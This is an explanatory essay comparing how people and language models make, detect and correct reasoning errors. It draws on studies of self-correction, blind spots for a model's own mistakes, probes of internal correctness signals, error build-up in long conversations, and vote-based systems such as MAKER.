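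Psychologists often explain effort by saying that people have two reasoning systems, a fast, intuitive one and a slow one that follows rules. Belief bias and the Wason task were among the original reasons for this idea. Some AI researchers say that language models have only the fast system. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a single network can behave in both ways. On the puddles-and-seas task, a few worked examples changed Chinchilla's answers from strongly biased to almost perfect.

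A trained logician with pen, paper and enough time can apply a rule regardless of a problem's content. The experiments don't show that most people could do so across many kinds of problem, or that a model given similar help couldn't, so that part of the difference between people and models is assumed.

### Learning from less

Millière and Buckner note that language models see orders of magnitude more words than any child, a difference that is well established. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 30,000 years to read the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3. Lappin concludes that models are also, for the most part, less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks.

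This difference in how people and models learn doesn't establish that they differ in what they do afterwards. A person who needs ten years to learn chess may end up playing like someone who needed two. But the difference does make the same exam result better evidence of reasoning from a student than from a model, because the model is more likely to have seen similar questions.

Children learn to reason from fewer words than language models do. This may be because they have a better way of learning, as some people conclude, or because they also learn from seeing, moving and talking to others, and inherit a brain shaped by evolution. We can't tell these explanations apart from the difference in word counts alone.

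### Different mistakes

Researchers have measured differences in where people and models go wrong. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), 313 people and 25 models answered questions about sentences with "if" in four languages. In one example, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn had not been mowed. When asked whether Paul got the money, people answered "no" over 88% of the time. Strictly, Mary's statement doesn't settle the question, since Paul might have earned €50 by tidying his room.

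Other sentences use "if" differently. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" normally means that the pizza is there either way. When people were told that John wasn't hungry, 57% of their answers were that there was pizza. The models usually applied one reading to every sentence. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the strict logical meaning, and eight read every "if" as "only if".

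Morosi and colleagues scored answers by whether they matched the interpretation they expected from people, so a model lost points for declining to conclude anything about Paul's €50, even though a logic teacher might have marked that answer correct. The result is good evidence that models interpret such sentences differently from people, but it doesn't show that models are worse at reasoning from what the sentences literally say.

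In the Wason task, the models in Lampinen and colleagues' study chose the matching cards less often than people did, but more often chose a card irrelevant to the rule, such as F. This difference is less certain because another way of scoring the models' answers made some of their mistakes look more like people's.

People and models also differ in what they ignore. Lappin describes an experiment in which people and models were shown a picture and then rated how natural some sentences sounded. The picture had little effect on people's ratings but moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale. Models can keep a long text available in full, but they may be worse than people at ignoring irrelevant details. That would fit with the models that subtracted the irrelevant apples.

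These differences matter when someone checks a model's work. A teacher knows where pupils usually make mistakes and looks there first. Someone who checks a model's work the same way may look carefully at a long, complicated step that the model got right and skip an easy sentence that it misread.

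## How people and models find and correct their errors

Everyone who relies on rules of thumb makes mistakes, and the most important difference between two reasoners who share the same rules may be whether they notice their mistakes. Someone who compares decimals by reading the digits after the point as whole numbers will say that 0.45 is larger than 0.5. If she then realizes that 0.5 is a half and 0.45 is less than a half, she can stop using the rule. If she never notices the mistake, she will keep making it, however good the rest of her reasoning is.

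Correcting the mistake takes four steps:

1. She detects that something is wrong, because 0.45 can't be more than a half.
2. She locates the fault, which is that the two decimals have different lengths.
3. She repairs it by writing 0.5 as 0.50 and comparing again.
4. She keeps the lesson and adds the zero next time.

A reasoner can manage one of these steps and fail at the next.

### What repairs are worth

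A 10-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so a player who gets 99.9% of them right has only a 36% chance of a perfect run. Suppose she also repairs 90% of her mistakes before they do any harm. Then only one move in 10,000 stays wrong, and her chance of success becomes

0.9999^1,023 ≈ 0.90

She is no better at choosing moves than she was before.

Checking can also do harm. If she also changes one right move in every 1,000 to a wrong one, about 1.1 moves in 1,000 end up wrong, and her chance of getting all 1,023 moves right falls to 0.9989^1,023 ≈ 0.32. She would have done better not to check. Nearly all her moves are right to begin with, so even a slight tendency to change right moves can cancel out the benefit of being very good at fixing wrong ones.

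### How people sense a mistake

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 2013 the psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues found that people who gave the wrong answer were less confident in it than in their answer to an easier version, in which the bat simply costs $1. De Neys calls this conflict detection. These people seem to have sensed a problem without locating it, since otherwise they would presumably have fixed it. Some people, however, show no sign of doubt.

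Valerie Thompson and her colleagues studied what makes people reconsider an answer. They asked people for the first answer that came to mind and how right it felt, then gave them as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt more right, people spent less time reconsidering it and changed it less often. But this feeling was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. It depended partly on how easily the answer had come to mind, and a rule of thumb produces answers just as easily outside its limits as inside them.

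People can also register an error that they don't report. In 2010 Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists use a program that secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted others. The typists tended to believe the screen and took the blame for mistakes they hadn't made, but their fingers slowed down only after real mistakes.

People can also be bad at judging their own answers. Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues found in the 1970s that people were wrong far too often when they said they were certain. When Justin Kruger and his colleagues examined the erasure marks on more than 1,500 multiple-choice exam papers, changes from wrong to right were about twice as common as changes from right to wrong. Yet students tend to believe they should stick with their first answer.

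### Asking a model to check its answer

Early studies reported that language models improved a great deal when asked to review their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. They repeated the procedure without the key, having a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again.

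| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

A model that reviews its answers can change right ones to wrong ones. GPT-4 at first got 191 of 200 maths questions right, which left only 9 to correct. After one review, it had 183 right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and suggest that asking for a review may itself push a model towards a different answer.

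With the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but this shows very little about its ability to correct itself, because most of the gain came from using the key to protect right answers. Each question has five options. If a model kept every right answer and replaced each wrong one with up to two random guesses among the remaining options, it would correct half of its wrong answers on average, and its score would rise to 87.9%.

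These models are from 2023, and the results concern prompting, not training. A later survey by Kamoi and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reached much the same conclusion about prompted models, except for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

Language models struggle to correct their mistakes partly because they struggle to find them. In 2024, Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models were bad at finding the first wrong step in a chain of thought, but could often correct it when told where it was.

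### Mistakes that seem to be somebody else's

People are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. In a 2016 study, Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and two colleagues had people solve simple reasoning problems and justify their answers, then showed them answers and arguments that supposedly came from someone else. On one problem, the answer and argument were actually the participant's own. More than half of those who didn't notice this rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid. They were able to see the flaws in their own reasoning, but only looked carefully when they thought someone else had written it.

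Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found something similar in language models. The experiment places the same mistake, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The size of the "blind spot" is

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80 of 100 mistakes in users' messages but only 28 of the same 100 in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop from 80 to 28. The average over 14 ordinary models was 64.5%. The models had the knowledge to correct many of their own mistakes, since they often corrected the same ones in users' messages.

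Tsui traces this blind spot to the examples that developers use in fine-tuning, which seldom show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. In several standard collections of such examples, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot of ordinary models by 89%.

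When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only about 4% to 11%, so the 64.5% doesn't mean that models could fix two-thirds of the mistakes they normally miss. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Moving a mistake into the user's message also changes the task. The model has to reply to the user, but when the mistake is in its own reply, it can treat "The answer is 3" as the end and stop.

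### Learning to change course

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to backtrack, which means abandoning a line of work and returning to an earlier point. Training rewards responses that reach the right answer by correcting a mistake, which makes rechecking more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) both attribute R1-Zero's rechecking to this kind of training. The same reward also reinforces pointless rechecking if the final answer is right.

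*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that R1 is reconsidering. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether models really change strategy and whether it helps. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o search more than a million chains of thought for such changes. On maths problems, the smallest model changed strategy in under 3% of its chains. It reached the right answer in 14% of those chains, compared with 33% of the others.

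These figures don't show that changing course does harm. People who cross out half a page of working also get more wrong answers, because they got stuck. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem and found that those that changed strategy still did worse, but an attempt that has already gone wrong is also more likely to change strategy. Their evidence about R1 is doubtful, because they report its rate of strategy changes as at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another.

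The smallest model also answered a second time, with an added prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy at maths rose from 32% to 41%, and the gain was larger when the model had been uncertain. It changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, about the same ratio as for the students in the exam study.

This seems to contradict the results from 2023, but the starting scores explain part of the difference. The model corrected 23% of its wrong answers and made 23% of its right ones wrong. Its score rose because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that started at 95% would lose about 22 points and gain only one.

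### A signal inside the network

Like the typists' fingers, a network's internal state may register mistakes that the model doesn't report. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in open reasoning models. They split long chains of thought at each intermediate answer and trained a small probe to predict from the network's internal state whether that answer was right. The probe for one Llama-based model scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time on a set of maths problems, but only 67% of the time on logic puzzles.

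The models often kept working after reaching an answer that the probe rated as very likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues stopped them at that point and used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. They conclude that the models have a notion of correctness but don't make good use of it.

"Know" may be too strong a word. The researchers trained the probe on answers marked right or wrong, and the model didn't have those marks while it was working. The probe could also be detecting something simpler, such as how easy the problem is, which would fit with how often it could predict whether an answer would be right well before the model had written it. A better test would compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. If the probe could still distinguish them, and changing the internal state made the model go back and recheck, the network would have something much closer to the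 doubt De Neys found in people.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

People usually get better at a simple task as they repeat it, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that language models often get worse. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then gave it one word at a time and had it add that word's number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

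The researchers counted a turn as right if the model added correctly to whatever total it had, so an early mistake doesn't by itself explain this decline. To find the cause, they rewrote the conversation so that the model's earlier answers contained more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes there were, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Very large models stayed accurate in a long conversation when all their earlier answers were right, but they too got worse when some were wrong.

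Sinha and colleagues suggest that models make more mistakes after earlier ones because they are trained to continue text. A page of sums that is full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them further down, so a model that predicts the page well will make mistakes too. A careful person who finds three errors in her accounts becomes more suspicious of the rest, but if this explanation is right, errors on the page lead a model to make more.

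Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their training had rewarded correct answers, or because the software had removed their earlier chains of thought from the conversation. Their new chains of thought didn't refer to the earlier answers, so the models may have avoided the problem by starting afresh, without detecting any mistake. Asking ordinary models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it.

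### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and started afresh on every move. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026) notes that splitting up a task this way prevents earlier errors from building up in the text, because the text isn't passed on.

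The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a lead of k votes with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting.

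Real mistakes aren't fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds. They reduced the problem by having the surrounding program discard any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Length was a useful warning sign because answers above roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with around one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

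Voting helps correct slips, because they differ from one attempt to the next, but it can't correct a rule of thumb that gives the same wrong answer every time. If every copy of a model uses the faulty rule for decimals, a thousand copies will all pick 0.45 over 0.5, and the system will assign very high confidence to the wrong answer.

### Groups of people and groups of copies

Discussion can correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes alone. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them. This would explain why someone thinking alone tends to look for support for their first answer. They cite a study by David Moshman and Molly Geil in which 9% of individuals chose the right cards in Wason's four-card task, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

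Some groups must have worked out the answer together, rather than being convinced by a member who already had it. If 9% of people can solve the task alone, the chance that a group of six includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.91^6, or about 43%, which is too low to account for all the successes. A majority vote before the discussion would almost always have been wrong.

In early results for models, by contrast, voting beat discussion. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 discuss school maths problems for two rounds. The copies got 83.0% right, while a majority vote among nine separate answers, the same number as the discussion produced, got 88.2%. On this evidence, most of the benefit of discussion came from having several attempts. However, one copy alone already got about 77% of these problems right, which makes voting hard to beat. A fairer comparison with people would use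 problems that most copies get wrong at first.

A second copy of the model can also review finished work. *Cross-Context Review* proposes doing this in a new session, so that the work no longer appears as the model's own output. The paper hypothesizes that this removes the blind spot Tsui found, but it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A fresh copy has the same weights and therefore the same rules of thumb, so it should be better at catching careless slips than at questioning a method it would have chosen itself.

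### Whose correction it is

It makes more sense to judge a correction by which of the four steps the reasoner did than by whether the reasoner had outside help. If outside help disqualified a correction, people would get little credit for theirs, because scientists rely on reviewers, accountants rely on software, and most of the people who solved the Wason task in groups would probably have failed alone.

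When a coding agent runs a test that fails, the test detects the mistake, but the agent locates and repairs it by reading the error message, finding the faulty line and rewriting it. The agent deserves even more credit if it chose to run the test because it was unsure. Much the same is true of a mathematician who uses a proof checker.

In a good discussion, a person who chose the wrong cards can come to understand why that choice was wrong. MAKER corrected mistakes differently. No copy of the model was told that another had disagreed with it, and none revised its answer. A program counted the votes, and people had chosen the strategy and divided up the task. The system as a whole corrected mistakes and can fairly be called reliable at this puzzle, but its success is no evidence that GPT-4.1 mini can correct itself.

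### Keeping the lesson

Someone who understands why the 3 was the wrong card may do better next time, although people are unreliable at this too. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe found that people are especially likely to correct an error after feedback if they were confident in their wrong answer, perhaps because they are surprised. Andrew Butler and colleagues later found that these errors tend to come back after a week if people have forgotten the right answer.

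A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so if a user corrects the model's rule for decimals, the correction lasts only for that conversation. Even if a thousand users correct the same mistake, the model can still make it with the next user.

Developers can make a correction last by training the model further. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrected mistakes, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical mistakes, so what it learned was fairly general. Every copy of a retrained model has the improvement at once, which no human teacher can achieve with students. But people choose which mistakes to include in the training examples, so they have to know about them first.

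Some systems also let a model save notes for later sessions. A note such as "add zeros before comparing decimals" could serve as a remembered lesson without changing the model's weights. It helps only if the model reads it at the right moment and recognises that the old rule fails on the current problem.
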